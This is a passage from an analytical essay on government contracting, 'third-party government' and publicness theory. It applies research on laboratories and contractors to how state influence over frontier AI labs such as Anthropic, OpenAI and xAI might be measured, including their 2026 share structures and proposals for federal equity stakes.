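Price and Nieburg wrote mainly about weapons and space. In 1981 the political scientist Lester Salamon argued that most of the federal government now worked in a similar way, which he called "third-party government". The third parties are the banks, hospitals, universities, charities, companies and state governments that carry out federal programs.

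Salamon (2001), in *The New Governance and the Tools of Public Action*, uses loan guarantees to show how power passes to third parties. The government promises to repay a bank if a borrower defaults, because it wants certain people to get loans they would not otherwise get. But a loan officer at the bank decides which eligible applicants get the money. The loan officer has a banker's priorities, so the program will probably help different people than it would if the government lent the money itself. Salamon argues that third parties exercise discretion over public money, and that in many programs they exercise most of it.

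Salamon estimated that goods and services that federal employees provided directly made up only about 5 percent of federal activity in 1999, and contracts in the strict sense another 6 percent or so. His $3.6 trillion total for federal activity is a strange sum, since it adds tax breaks, loan guarantees and the cost of regulation to ordinary spending, but the direct share would be small on any reasonable count.

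Another political scientist, Donald Kettl, examined the management problem in *Government by Proxy* (1988). An official can give a subordinate an order, but has to use incentives and conditions to influence a bank or a contractor. The official also needs good information about what the proxy is doing, which is hard to get when the proxy is the main source of it.

H. Brinton Milward and Keith Provan studied an extreme case, the mental health system in Tucson, Arizona. The state and federal governments paid for the services, but Arizona hired a private nonprofit, ADAPT, to deal with the more than twenty agencies that provided them. Salamon describes this as contracting out the contracting. No state or federal official met the patients or the people who treated them. An official who wanted to know whether the treatment was any good had to ask ADAPT, which had chosen the agencies.

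"Governing the Hollow State" (2000), by Milward and Provan, describes a hollow state as a government that relies on third parties, often nonprofits, to deliver social services and act in its name. When Milward and Provan compared mental health care in four American cities, patients did best in Providence, Rhode Island. Private organizations provided the care there too, but one central agency coordinated most of it and the state supervised that agency directly. Four cities are too few to settle much, but the comparison suggests that a hollow state can get decent results if it keeps control over the agency that coordinates the services.

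### The smart buyer

*Sharing Power* (Kettl, 1994) challenges a common argument for contracting, that competition will keep contractors honest. A household that dislikes its plumber can hire another, but Kettl argued that the government rarely buys in markets like this. There may be only one or two sellers, the product may not exist yet, and the government may not know exactly what it needs. In his case studies, the government had more trouble the further a market was from textbook competition.

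Kettl's remedy was for the government to become a "smart buyer", one that knows what it wants and can judge what it has bought. Bell's group had asked for much the same thing in 1962 under the name "sophisticated buyer". It complained that agencies invited bids for missiles and aircraft before working out usable specifications, so companies spent their best engineers' time on elaborate proposals. It also admitted that officials often could not tell good research from bad. They tended to check whether the contractor had followed the financial and administrative rules, because they knew how to do that.

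Two of Kettl's cases, toxic waste and nuclear weapons, show what happens when a buyer lacks this ability.

Congress created the Superfund program in 1980 to clean up the country's worst toxic waste sites, and put the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in charge. The agency had little experience of such work and few people who could do it. Working out what a site needed meant drilling wells and testing the soil and groundwater, so the EPA hired engineering firms to investigate sites and compare possible remedies. An official might then have to choose between covering an old dump with clay and digging it up at many times the cost. The choice depended on how fast the chemicals were moving toward the local wells, which the official knew mainly from the engineering firm's study.

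An agency needs its own hydrogeologists to check such a study. Without them, it can accept the study or pay a second firm to review it, but it may be no better at judging the second firm. The firms with the right skills were also likely to have worked for the chemical companies that would have to pay for the cleanup. So the EPA needed to know enough to notice when a recommendation suited one of the contractor's other clients.

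The agency also used a contractor to run the hotline that answered questions about Superfund. In 1989 Senator David Pryor asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether this was "inherently governmental" work, meaning work that only officials may do. Pryor asked the same about two practices at the Department of Energy, where contractors reviewed decisions on security clearances and drafted testimony to Congress. According to Guttman, who worked for Pryor on such inquiries, the auditors answered that it depends on how much discretion and judgment the contractor exercises, regardless of who signs the final document. They did not consider it enough that the Secretary of Energy could review the clearance decisions or had read out the testimony in person.

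This test is sensible but hard to apply. In 1991 the same auditors found that the EPA and the Departments of Energy and Transportation had hired contractors for work that might have been inherently governmental. According to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Contracting for Services* (2001), the auditors could not reach a firm conclusion because nobody had clearly defined "inherently governmental."

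The second case is nuclear weapons production. Since the Manhattan Project, the government has mostly owned the weapons plants and laboratories and hired companies or universities to run them. In 1980 the Department of Energy had about 20,000 employees and between 100,000 and 200,000 people working under contract. Pryor's subcommittee concluded from the contracts that it was hard to see "what, if anything, is left for officials to do".

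Pryor investigated the Department of Energy again in 1989 and 1990. Contractors had been writing the Secretary's testimony without the Secretary's knowledge. The department knew that each support contractor cost about $25,000 a year more than an official would have, but limits on the number of federal employees kept it from hiring officials. It had also hired a contractor to help promote a controversial change to a nuclear nonproliferation treaty in Congress, without realizing that the contractor was reporting to the foreign parties who would benefit.

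The consequences were worse at the weapons plants. Rockwell International ran Rocky Flats, a government-owned plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of nuclear warheads. The FBI raided the plant in June 1989, and in 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in a case brought by the Justice Department. Its $18.5 million fine was less than the performance bonuses the Department of Energy had paid it for running the plant.

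Lack of expertise is only part of the explanation. Federal prosecutors also blamed a departmental culture that put weapons production ahead of environmental law, and a well-informed buyer with the same priorities might have paid the same bonuses. The testimony and the treaty work are clearer examples of lost control because in both cases the department did not know what its contractors were doing.

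### How a buyer loses control

The Bell Report and the later cases suggest a sequence of four steps.

1. **The state lacks a skill.** It has to build a missile or clean up a waste dump, and it doesn't employ people who know how. Civil service pay and hiring rules make it slow to recruit them.
2. **The state buys the skill.** A contractor can start sooner. Congress may also have capped the number of federal employees without capping the number of contractors. When NASA laid off federal employees at its Marshall center in Alabama, they complained in court that contractors were doing civil servants' work. According to Guttman, the appeals court recognized that NASA used the contracts to get around the cap, and ruled that the law allowed it.
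3. **The state loses the people who could judge the work.** Some leave for the contractors, where the pay and the projects are better. Others retire, and the agency has trouble replacing them because it no longer does work that would attract or train a successor.
4. **The state relies on the seller's advice.** Officials ask contractors what to buy next, how much it should cost and whether the last purchase worked.

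The fourth step leads back to the first. The Bureau of the Budget thought one of the most serious effects of contracting was that it gave the government an alternative to fixing its own laboratories. An agency that can always buy a skill has less reason to rebuild it, so it will start its next project with an even larger gap in its own expertise.

An agency may not know how much it is buying from contractors. In April 2002 the Army's estimates of its support contractors ranged from 100,000 to 600,000 people, according to Guttman (2017), in *Government by Contract*. Around the same time, the Defense Department hired a contractor to find out how much it was spending on contracts for services.

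The third step is the most open to dispute, because an agency can prevent it. Bell told Congress in 1962 that the government should do some development work itself alongside its contractors, because otherwise it would not learn which skills it needed to keep. According to *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962*, an article on the defense purchasing blog Acquisition Talk, the Pentagon then tried to strengthen its laboratories, and a 1966 study called Project Hindsight rated them about as good as industry. The article attributes their later decline largely to McNamara's budget reforms, which favored one winning design run by one lead contractor and left in-house organizations without budgets of their own. If that is right, the government lost its expertise partly through budgeting choices it could have made differently.

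### The case for contracting

Critics of contracting seldom say what the government should have done instead in 1945. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in 1997 that developing nuclear weapons was inherently governmental work, but that the government could not recruit the necessary talent as civil servants. It therefore hired contractors to do the work on government land. His account contradicts the official rule that only government employees should do inherently governmental work. It is also a strong defense of breaking that rule, if the alternative was to have weaker scientists design the bombs.

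Bell's group added that universities are suited to basic research and that large companies can quickly assemble the people and equipment for a big development project. A company with commercial customers can also move staff on and off government work as needs change, which is harder for an agency with permanent employees.

The National Academy of Public Administration warned that, despite this flexibility, contracting can make a program harder to end, because the contractors and their supporters in Congress push to continue it. Contracting isn't always cheaper, either. In 1994 congressional auditors thought agencies might have been able to perform a number of contracted services in-house for less.

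The third argument is Price's, that private organizations are a check on a central bureaucracy. The Bell Report makes a version of this argument, that a mixture of public and private institutions gives more people a chance to propose and criticize ideas. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows why this could matter. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in unusually cold weather. NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight. Thiokol's original advice was right, but the company was not independent enough of NASA, its customer, to stand by it.

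In *The Contracting State*, the legal scholar Jody Freeman (2001) argues that an agency can use a contract to get a private company to accept public aims that the agency has no legal power to impose. The contract can also let the people it is meant to help hold both sides to their promises. A contract with a private prison could, for example, give prisoners an enforceable right to medical care. Contracting could then leave the public with more control than before, or at least no less. But somebody has to write those terms and notice when the company breaks them, so Freeman's argument works best for a government that is already a smart buyer.

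### Guttman on the reformers' hopes

Guttman has written about contractors since the 1970s, and his two later assessments start with what the postwar reformers wanted. The reformers hoped that private organizations would bring both expertise and political support for larger federal programs. They also hoped these organizations would counterbalance the official bureaucracy and make a growing government less frightening to voters.

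Guttman credits the contract system with the Manhattan and Apollo projects, victory in the Cold War and advances in medicine, but he also thinks that Bell's fears came true. Presidents of both parties limited the number of federal employees while Congress kept adding programs, so agencies hired contractors whether or not the work was suitable for them. The principle that only officials may do inherently governmental work remained formally in force, but Guttman calls it a "fiction" and a "figleaf".

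Guttman is most persuasive about the law. Many of the rules Americans have built up over two centuries to restrain officials do not cover a contractor who sits at the next desk and does the same job. Courts have held that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover contractors even when they make decisions for an agency. Federal employees can go to prison for working on matters in which they have a financial stake, but he points out that this law does not govern contractors' staff. Agencies also usually leave contractors out of their phone books and organization charts, so the reformers who wanted to avoid a big, visible bureaucracy to some extent just made it harder to see.

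His examples from the Obama years are weaker. Guttman cites Edward Snowden, who leaked secrets from the National Security Agency while working for a contractor, and the failed launch of the government's health insurance website in 2013. But Chelsea Manning, who leaked hundreds of thousands of documents in 2010, was a soldier, and government employees have also botched large computer projects. Guttman does not compare how often such failures happen with and without contractors, so his examples do not show that contracting made them more likely.

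Guttman also took part in these disputes, advising Pryor's investigations and later bringing a whistleblower case against a large contractor. Investigators look for abuses, so their files are good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often it does. The Army's inability to count its contractors is harder to dismiss because the Army itself reported it.

### Influence from the contractor to the state

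The four-step sequence shows a gap in publicness theory. Bozeman's grid measures how much political authority affects a company and how much control the company has over its own money, but not how much the company influences the government. Two contractors could occupy the same point on the grid even if one followed officials' instructions and the other wrote the plans that those officials approved.

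A defender of the theory could reply that political authority includes powers the government grants, so a contractor that reviews security clearances already counts as more public. That reply covers powers the government knowingly handed over, but not the Secretary of Energy's testimony. No one had decided to let a contractor speak for the secretary, and the secretary did not know it was happening.

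The government and its contractors can influence each other. The economist Murray Weidenbaum, who joined the Treasury under President Nixon, thought the government was changing its contractors, the reverse of what critics of the military-industrial complex believed. As Kirkus Reviews describes his argument, companies that worked for the government were reorganizing themselves to serve it and losing touch with private customers. Weidenbaum and Nieburg could both be right about the same firm. The Martin Company could hardly have survived without the military, which in turn could not quickly have found another company to finish Martin's missiles.

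The sale of the US Enrichment Corporation shows that a company can have a strong bargaining position even after the government gives up ownership. The corporation enriched uranium for nuclear power plants and bought uranium from dismantled Russian warheads on the government's behalf. The government sold it to private investors in 1998. According to the National Academy of Public Administration, the new company could not make enough money while meeting the obligations that Congress had placed on it. Congress appropriated $325 million to preserve the Russian agreement. In 1999 the company announced that it would abandon a new enrichment technology in which the government had invested more than $1 billion. In 2000 President Clinton announced another $630 million for severance pay and new technology. The corporation had become less public by the ownership test, but the government had to keep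 paying because it still needed the uranium deal to work.

In a more recent case, President Trump threatened in June 2025 to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts, and Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft. Dragon was then the only American craft that NASA had certified to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours, and Trump did not carry out his. Each could have seriously harmed the other, but a measure of the state's influence on SpaceX would leave out the harm SpaceX could have done to the state.

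A classification that included the contractor's influence would have to consider how long the agency would need to replace the supplier, whether the agency employs people who can check the supplier's work, and who drafts the requirements for the next contract. Revenue figures don't show any of this. The Pentagon could replace a cleaning company in a month even if it provided all of the company's income, while a large software company that gets 2 percent of its income from the Pentagon might be almost impossible to replace. Government could similarly come to rely on an AI lab in a way that would barely show in the lab's accounts.

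## Surveys and reviews: testing publicness on laboratories and firms

Rocky Flats and Superfund show that a government can lose control of its contractors, but not whether government influence usually changes how an organization behaves. Testing that requires comparing many organizations with different amounts of government influence. Bozeman and several colleagues began doing this in the 1980s with aerospace firms and research laboratories. These resemble AI labs more than a police department does, because they employ scientists and engineers to develop new technology and many are privately owned.

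### Aerospace firms and government money

According to Anderson, Bozeman made the first empirical test of the dimensional approach in 1984, on aerospace firms. Later in the decade, Bozeman and Michael Crow studied the history of the American aerospace industry through a group of companies that were all privately owned. This made the industry a good place to test the theory, because ownership could not explain why some of the companies might behave more like public bodies than others.

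The later study examined resource publicness, the extent to which an organization depends on government for money and other resources. Bozeman and Crow found that the companies received financial support from subsidies, trust funds, user charges and profits on government contracts, and that some of these sources came with tighter government constraints than others.

This makes resource publicness hard to measure by the obvious method, which is to take the share of a company's revenue that comes from the government. Suppose two companies each get a fifth of their revenue that way. One sells the army the same trucks it sells to builders. The other receives a subsidy on condition that it keeps a factory open in a particular town. Both get the same score, although the state has much more say over the second.

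Governments can also supply things other than money. Bozeman (2012), in *GRIs in the United States*, quotes the purchasing rules for federally funded research and development centers, which get at least 70 percent of their financial support from the government and work mostly in facilities that the government owns or pays for. A measure based on revenue would miss those facilities and the centers' access to government data. For an AI lab, the equivalent might be time on government-owned computers or access to classified data.

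Fast growth causes another problem, because the government's share of a company's revenue also depends on what the company earns elsewhere. Suppose a lab earns $1 billion one year, including $100 million from the government, and $6 billion the next, including $300 million from the government. The government's share has fallen from 10 percent to 5 percent, even though the lab's government business has tripled and officials may well have more say over what it builds.

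The government's share also depends on whether one divides by revenue or by spending. A lab that earns $10 billion, $3 billion of it from the government, and spends $20 billion gets 30 percent of its revenue from the state, but that money covers only 15 percent of its costs. A government laboratory spends roughly what it is given, so the two figures are about the same, but one needs both for a company funded partly by investors.

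### Laboratories with unclear owners

Crow and Bozeman (1987) argued in *A new typology for R&D laboratories* that analysts should stop sorting research laboratories into government, private and university ones, because "sector blurring" had made these categories outmoded. A university laboratory might depend on Pentagon contracts, for example, and a company might run a government-owned laboratory.

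For *A Comparative Analysis of Public, Semi-Public and Recently Privatised Research Centres*, Georghiou, Cox and colleagues (2003) built a database of 769 centers in Europe. Central governments owned 340 of them and nonprofit foundations owned 321. The researchers left out foundations that relied on commercial income unless a government was the main customer or the driving force behind them. Thirty laboratories had been privatized, and governments usually kept sponsoring privatized laboratories through contracts.

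Mark Emmert and Crow tested the idea in 1988 by comparing the outside relations of 250 American laboratories, many with ambiguous ownership, with their internal workings. As Anderson summarizes the results, the types of laboratory differed clearly in how much administration they had and in what they produced. But the two variables that best explained differences in publicness were the government's influence on a laboratory's goals and how the laboratory got its resources.

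The theory predicts this result, but the test was fairly easy to pass. When a laboratory's ownership is unclear, an ownership label can't explain much, and almost any other measure will look better by comparison. The result is also somewhat circular, because publicness means nearly the same thing as government influence over an organization's goals, so we would expect the two to go together. It would be more interesting to test whether government influence predicts something else, such as how much a laboratory publishes or how long it takes to buy a microscope.

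### The grid of government and market influence

Crow and Bozeman proposed classifying laboratories by the mix of government and market influence on them, and described the scheme in full in their book *Limited by Design* (1998). Rick Borchelt reviewed the book in *Making Sense of the National Labs* (1999), published in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. Crow and Bozeman counted any science or engineering facility with at least 25 staff as a laboratory. By that definition, the United States had 16,000 to 17,000 laboratories, including about 700 federal and more than 14,000 industrial ones. When they asked people with a stake in the system how many "national laboratories" there were, the answers ranged from 500 to 20,000.

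Each laboratory gets two ratings. Government influence is how much government shapes the laboratory's research agenda, through funding or in other ways. Market influence depends on whether the laboratory keeps its results as its own property, releases them to everyone, or does some of each. Each rating has three levels, which makes nine cells. In the table below, the names in quotation marks are Crow and Bozeman's, and the examples are only illustrations.

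| Government influence | Low market influence | Moderate market influence | High market influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | "Public science": a government physics laboratory that publishes everything | "Public science and technology": a government energy laboratory that also licenses inventions to companies | A weapons laboratory whose owner also sells its designs abroad |
| Moderate | "Hybrid science": a university chemistry laboratory with federal grants | An institute that works for both an industry and the government | An engine maker's laboratory with airline and air force customers |
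| Low | An institute that lives on private donations | A company's basic research group that publishes much of its work | A cosmetics maker's product laboratory |

The grid is meant to guide policy. Crow and Bozeman complained that the government had ignored this diversity for fifty years and treated even its own laboratories much alike. They wanted the basic research laboratories to avoid commercial work, and applied ones such as Argonne, near Chicago, to have their own money to bring inventions closer to market.

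A frontier AI lab that sells subscriptions and keeps its models secret would start in the bottom right corner, with the cosmetics maker. If officials gained more say over its research, it would move up the right-hand column without necessarily losing any customers.

Borchelt was not very impressed by the results. More than 90 percent of the government laboratories fell into two neighboring cells, "public science" and "public science and technology". (Borchelt describes these laboratories as having moderate to high market influence, but the names of the cells suggest low to moderate.) About 70 percent of the university laboratories fell into "hybrid science" or "public science". Borchelt thinks a classification should bring out relationships that people would otherwise miss. If nearly all government laboratories fall into two neighboring cells, knowing that the government owns a laboratory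 is enough to guess most of what the grid would add.

This objection is a good one for government laboratories but weaker for private ones, because "private" covers cosmetics makers, engine makers and weapons laboratories alike. Borchelt gives no matching figure for industrial laboratories, which made up the great majority of the total and are the kind an AI lab most resembles.

The surveys are also less independent of each other than their titles suggest. *Limited by Design* draws on a single long-running project, which Borchelt calls the National Comparative Research and Development Project. *Technology and knowledge transfer in energy R&D laboratories*, a paper from an earlier stage, describes the project's goals as finding out how public policy affects research organizations and what leads to technical advances. The book's bibliography lists at least 60 of Crow and Bozeman's own papers,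 and a quarter of the book is promotional text by the laboratories, which Borchelt found particularly annoying. The same few researchers devised the theory, designed many of the measures and reported that they worked. This is common in a young field, but it makes the studies weaker evidence than the same number of independent confirmations would be.

### What ownership explains and what influence explains

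The largest of the surveys, Bozeman and Crow's (1990) *The environments of U.S. R&D laboratories*, compared classifying 966 laboratories by sector (government, industry or university) with classifying them by their mix of political and market influence. Sector accounted well for red tape, but the mix of influences was more informative about scientific and technical output and about how much research the laboratories did jointly with others.

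A likely reason is that much red tape comes with a laboratory's legal status. A government laboratory normally has to hire under civil service rules and buy equipment under public purchasing rules, regardless of who uses its results. A company doing the same research under contract escapes most of those rules, even if the state provides all its funding. Bozeman's 2012 paper mentions that federally funded research centers benefit from hiring and purchasing rules closer to a private company's. A laboratory's research topics and collaborators depend more on who pays and what they ask for.

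If the same is true of AI labs, government contracts would change a lab's products and partners well before they made it feel like a government office. Defense contracts bring plenty of paperwork, but a lab could still hire an engineer in a week and set its own salaries. Anyone who judged a lab's publicness by its atmosphere would therefore underestimate it.

In *The "Publicness Puzzle" in Organization Theory* (1994), Bozeman and Bretschneider again studied research laboratories, using one statistical model to compare how well the two explanations accounted for what the laboratories produced and how they worked. They measured political influence on numerical scales, as well as asking whether a laboratory was public or private. According to Anderson, two of the measures covered the publicness of a laboratory's goals and agenda, and two covered its communications with government.

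Political influence added information to a model that already included ownership, and ownership still mattered with political influence in the model. Political influence is therefore more than an indirect measure of ownership, and ownership matters for reasons beyond greater interference by public owners. Bozeman had proposed a grid with no separate scale for ownership, so this result counts somewhat against the pure form of his theory and in favor of recording ownership separately, as Perry and Rainey did.

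Two 1990 studies of organizations other than laboratories had similar results. Stuart Bretschneider compared how government bodies and businesses managed information, and David Coursey and Bozeman compared how government, business and nonprofit organizations made decisions. In both studies, ownership and the dimensional measures each explained some of the variation. Coursey and Bozeman found significant differences in decision-making even after allowing for what the organizations did.

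Marianne Antonsen and Torben Jørgensen studied only public organizations in Denmark and still found large differences among them. Those with high publicness had complex tasks, many outside groups to satisfy, conflicting demands and managers with little autonomy. They also resisted the business-style reforms that were fashionable in the 1990s. But Antonsen and Jørgensen defined publicness by attachment to public sector values, such as due process, so their results are not directly comparable with the American ones. It is also hard to tell whether publicness or complexity came first, since an organization may attract political attention because its job is complicated.

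### What managers reported

Some of scholars' most confident beliefs about public organizations found little support in surveys of managers. In *Comparing Public and Private Organizations* (2000), Rainey and Bozeman reviewed two decades of such research. Nearly all scholars agreed that public organizations have vaguer and more complicated goals than businesses, which can measure their profits. Yet public managers answered survey questions about their goals much as business managers did. They also reported no more formal rules overall, despite the "chorus of assertions" that government is full of them. However, they complained far more than business managers about rules on personnel and purchasing.

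The last finding fits the survey of 966 laboratories well. Red tape in government seems to be concentrated in a few tasks, such as firing people and buying things, where the law treats public bodies differently.

The finding about goals is harder to interpret. The scholars may have been wrong, but a police chief who says the department's goals are clear may mean only that everyone knows the job, even if voters disagree bitterly about whether the police should concentrate on burglary or speeding. Rainey returned to the question with other colleagues and measured different kinds of vagueness separately. In a study of 115 US federal agencies, Jung Wook Lee, Rainey and Young Han Chun found that agencies with a higher political profile had less clear priorities and less clear ways of judging success. This may apply to AI labs, which have a much higher political profile than most laboratories ever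 had.

George Boyne found a similar pattern in 2002 when he reviewed 34 studies comparing public agencies with private firms. Only three of the supposed differences had good support. Public organizations were more bureaucratic, and their managers were less materialistic and less committed to their organizations. The finding on bureaucracy seems to conflict with the managers' reports about formal rules, though this may be partly a matter of definition, since an organization can have many written rules without its managers finding them a nuisance.

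### Does publicness change performance?

None of this shows whether public organizations perform better or worse. Andrews and colleagues started with 129 articles on the subject and could use only 31. According to Anderson, they discarded the other 98 because the articles were theoretical or reviewed earlier work, did not compare organizations with different degrees of publicness, had unsuitable measures of performance, or had no statistical tests. They also left out studies that focused on privatization or contracting.

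Most of the remaining studies dealt with ownership and, on balance, showed no significant relationship between it and an organization's efficiency or effectiveness. Public ownership seemed to go with more equal treatment of the people served, but only three studies covered this. A few studies dealt with funding and gave weak evidence that public money might go with greater efficiency. Only two dealt with control by politics or the market.

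Andrews and colleagues' abstract is less bleak than Anderson's reading of their review. They write that publicness affects efficiency and equity, but that the size and direction of the effect vary from study to study. Both readings rest mainly on evidence about ownership, the one thing a contract or regulation would leave unchanged at an AI lab. Two studies are too few to conclude much about political control. Leaving out contracting makes sense for a review that compares types of organization, but it excludes the research most relevant to how a private lab might become more public.

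Among the 31 studies, publicness had larger effects in those that had small samples, looked at organizations only once, or did little to control for other differences. Part of the measured effect therefore probably comes from weak study design. For example, a public hospital might have a higher death rate because ambulances bring it the sickest patients, and a study that didn't adjust for this would make public ownership look responsible.

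Andrews and colleagues suspect that the dimensions also affect one another. Private owners are supposed to make a company efficient because they keep what it saves. But if a regulator dictates the company's strategy and products, the owners can do much less, and any advantage of private ownership may disappear. A study that compared only public and private owners would then find no effect and be unable to explain why. Researchers would need to include all three dimensions in the same study to detect this, and few of the studies included more than one.

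Anderson calls for an end to publicness studies partly because the large surveys needed to do them properly would cost more than anyone is likely to pay. Most of his evidence comes from health care, and some of it fits his conclusion well. Virginie Pérotin and colleagues compared public and private hospitals in England, using reports from patients whose care the National Health Service had paid for. After they allowed for differences between the patients and between individual hospitals, ownership had no effect on the quality that the average patient reported.

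But other studies in the same article point to a difference. Pauline Rosenau and Stephen Linder collected 179 assessments of for-profit and nonprofit health care providers in the United States. The nonprofits did better in 59 percent of them and the for-profits in 12 percent, with mixed results or no difference in the rest. Anna Amirkhanyan and colleagues found that public and nonprofit nursing homes offered care of similar quality, and that both did significantly better than for-profit ones. So whether a nursing home's owners can keep the profits may matter much more than whether the government owns it. In Bozeman's terms, the right to keep profits is a matter of economic authority, so these findings hardly support giving up on the dimensional approach.

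Karen Eggleston and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of American hospitals and found that the apparent effect of ownership changed with the region, the period and the source of the data. Their conclusion differs from Anderson's claim that public and private organizations are "alike in all important respects". An effect that favors public owners in one place and private owners in another can average out to zero and still matter in both places. None of these comparisons covers a for-profit company under nonprofit control, like OpenAI.

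### Experiments on who pays

Surveys of funding are hard to interpret because governments choose which organizations to fund. If laboratories with federal money publish more, the money may have caused it, or officials may have picked laboratories that already published a lot. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding what each participant is told about the source of the money.

Gene Brewer and Gene Brewer Jr. tested the effect of public funding in 2011 on people working on research tasks. Participants were faster, more accurate and more vigilant when a government agency was paying for the research than when the money was private. The Brewers concluded that the public sector is better at providing services that need vigilant workers. A short task is weak evidence for that, because people may try harder for a public cause for an hour and still behave differently in a job they have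 held for ten years.

Xu and Li (2022), in *Resource Publicness Matters in Organizational Perceptions*, studied outsiders instead of workers. In two online experiments, people judged American care centers for the elderly that were funded by the government, donations or fees. They saw the donation-funded centers as the warmest and most competent, followed by the government-funded centers and then the fee-funded ones. Xu and Li conclude that these judgments may affect which service people choose.

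The organizations people liked best were neither the most public nor the most private, so the order doesn't fit a single line from public to private. Knowing that an organization doesn't depend on customers' fees isn't enough to predict how people will see it. The experiments measured reputation, so they can't show whether the donation-funded centers provided better care. People who trust the government to pay for a grandmother's care may also not trust it to pay for an AI system that could help with surveillance.

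### From ordinary laboratories to a few huge firms

The laboratory surveys give the best available evidence that government influence can matter apart from ownership. Applying them to four AI labs is much more doubtful, partly because of differences in size. Of the 557 European centers for which Georghiou and colleagues had staff numbers, the 18 largest employed 43 percent of all the scientists, while the 237 centers with between 10 and 49 scientists employed 6 percent. A survey average that counts each center once gives those 18 about 3 percent of the weight, so it describes the typical center well, even though most of the scientists worked in very different ones.

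The researchers also had to decide what counted as one organization. Each of Germany's big research associations is a single legal body with many institutes. The researchers entered the parent associations and their ten largest institutes, and took care not to count anything twice in the analysis. They gave similar bodies in Spain and Italy one entry each. The same problem arises with Google DeepMind and xAI, which are parts of larger companies.

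Most of these surveys measured each laboratory once, so they compare different laboratories at one moment. For AI, people want to forecast how a single lab will change after the state gains influence over it. Comparing organizations and following one over time can give different results, as they did in Welch's study of tuition at public universities, where even the comparison between universities depended on how Welch constructed the index of control. A laboratory that has worked for the Navy since 1950 has had decades to hire people who like that work, but a company that took its first large defense contract last year has not had that time, and some of its staff may have joined on the understanding that it would never take one.

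The laboratories also faced a different kind of political authority from today's AI labs. Bozeman's 2012 paper describes American presidents and congressional leaders as largely ignoring government laboratories unless there is a scandal or a laboratory is in a politician's own district. Mid-level program managers allocate most of the money at many of these laboratories and keep the work in line with their agencies' priorities. Their influence is steady and fairly predictable. In 2026, by contrast, the US president has taken a personal interest in the leading AI labs. A change of mood in the White House could alter a lab's position in a week, and a survey of 966 laboratories in the 1980s would not help anyone predict that.

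The surveys also did not measure the laboratories' influence on the government. Asking about it would have been of little use for most of the 966 laboratories, since the government could do without any one of them.

A larger survey would not solve these problems, because there are only a handful of frontier AI labs and a single official decision may apply to just one of them. According to Anderson, Rainey recommended in 2011 that researchers draw large, representative samples of many types of organization, including public and private ones that vary in publicness. That advice is sensible for studying hospitals or chemistry laboratories, which number in the thousands. Researchers studying frontier AI labs can instead follow each one over the years and record what changes when its owners, customers or legal duties change.

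## Company filings and contract records: who owns and pays for the labs

Following each lab over the years requires records that other people can check. The best records are on ownership, including the share prospectuses that Anthropic and SpaceX both issued in 2026, which set out who would hold the votes. Records of government money are less complete, because an agency may pay through a reseller and a lab inside a larger company may not publish its own revenue.

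### Income without votes, and votes without income

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on the company's profits and a vote on how to run it. Many technology companies issue some shares that carry mostly profit rights or mostly votes, so an owner's percentage stake in a lab can be a poor guide to their control over it.

Anthropic has separated ownership from control more than most labs. Before its listing, it projected that Amazon would own 14.7 percent of its stock and Google 13.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The listing was larger than planned, so the real figures are probably a little lower. These are Class N shares, which earn the same as ordinary Class A shares but generally have no vote. Amazon and Google could therefore receive more than a quarter of whatever Anthropic pays its shareholders while having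 almost no say in choosing its directors.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the seven founders holds a single Class F share. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the documents as leaving the founders in charge indefinitely, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust taking over only once enough of them leave. On this reading, the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

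xAI's parent, SpaceX, uses a more common method, which is to give some shares extra votes. Each Class A share has one vote and each Class B share has ten. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 8.25 billion Class A shares and 5.33 billion Class B shares in October. The Class B shares therefore make up 39 percent of the stock but carry 87 percent of the votes, and their holders also elect a majority of the board. In June the company expected Elon Musk to have about 82.4 percent of the votes after the listing, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

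If the US government bought every Class A share of SpaceX, it would own 61 percent of the company, and the ownership test would class SpaceX as a state-owned enterprise. But the government would have only 13 percent of the votes, and Musk could still choose most of the directors.

Voting power does not closely match ownership stakes at any of the four labs. Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind. Alphabet's shares carry one vote, ten votes or none, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half the votes with a much smaller part of the stock. OpenAI's foundation has a minority stake but controls the whole board.

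Some governments own small stakes in these labs. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, and the Qatar Investment Authority bought into Anthropic in 2025. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Norway's oil fund owns shares in Alphabet. Alphabet is not considered partly Norwegian, because the fund invests for the return and holds too few votes to direct the company.

### A federal stake

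In June 2026 President Trump said he would meet AI companies about a "partnership" that would give Americans an equity stake in them. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to have 50 percent. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no clear legal mechanism for either plan. At the $850 billion valuation in that headline, half of OpenAI would be worth $425 billion, and a 5 percent stake, the size reportedly discussed for the company, $42.5 billion.

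Stan mentions earlier federal stakes in Intel and IBM, and the Intel deal is the obvious precedent. In August 2025 the government took just under 10 percent of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion. Congress had already set this money aside to support chip manufacturing, and Intel was waiting for much of it. The administration in effect turned Intel's grants into a share purchase. OpenAI is owed no comparable federal grants, so officials would have to persuade it to hand over shares, find the money to buy them, or get Congress to pass a law.

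The Intel shares also came with little control. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the government received a "golden share", which pays nothing but lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. Intel is more public by the ownership test, although the government has more formal say over US Steel.

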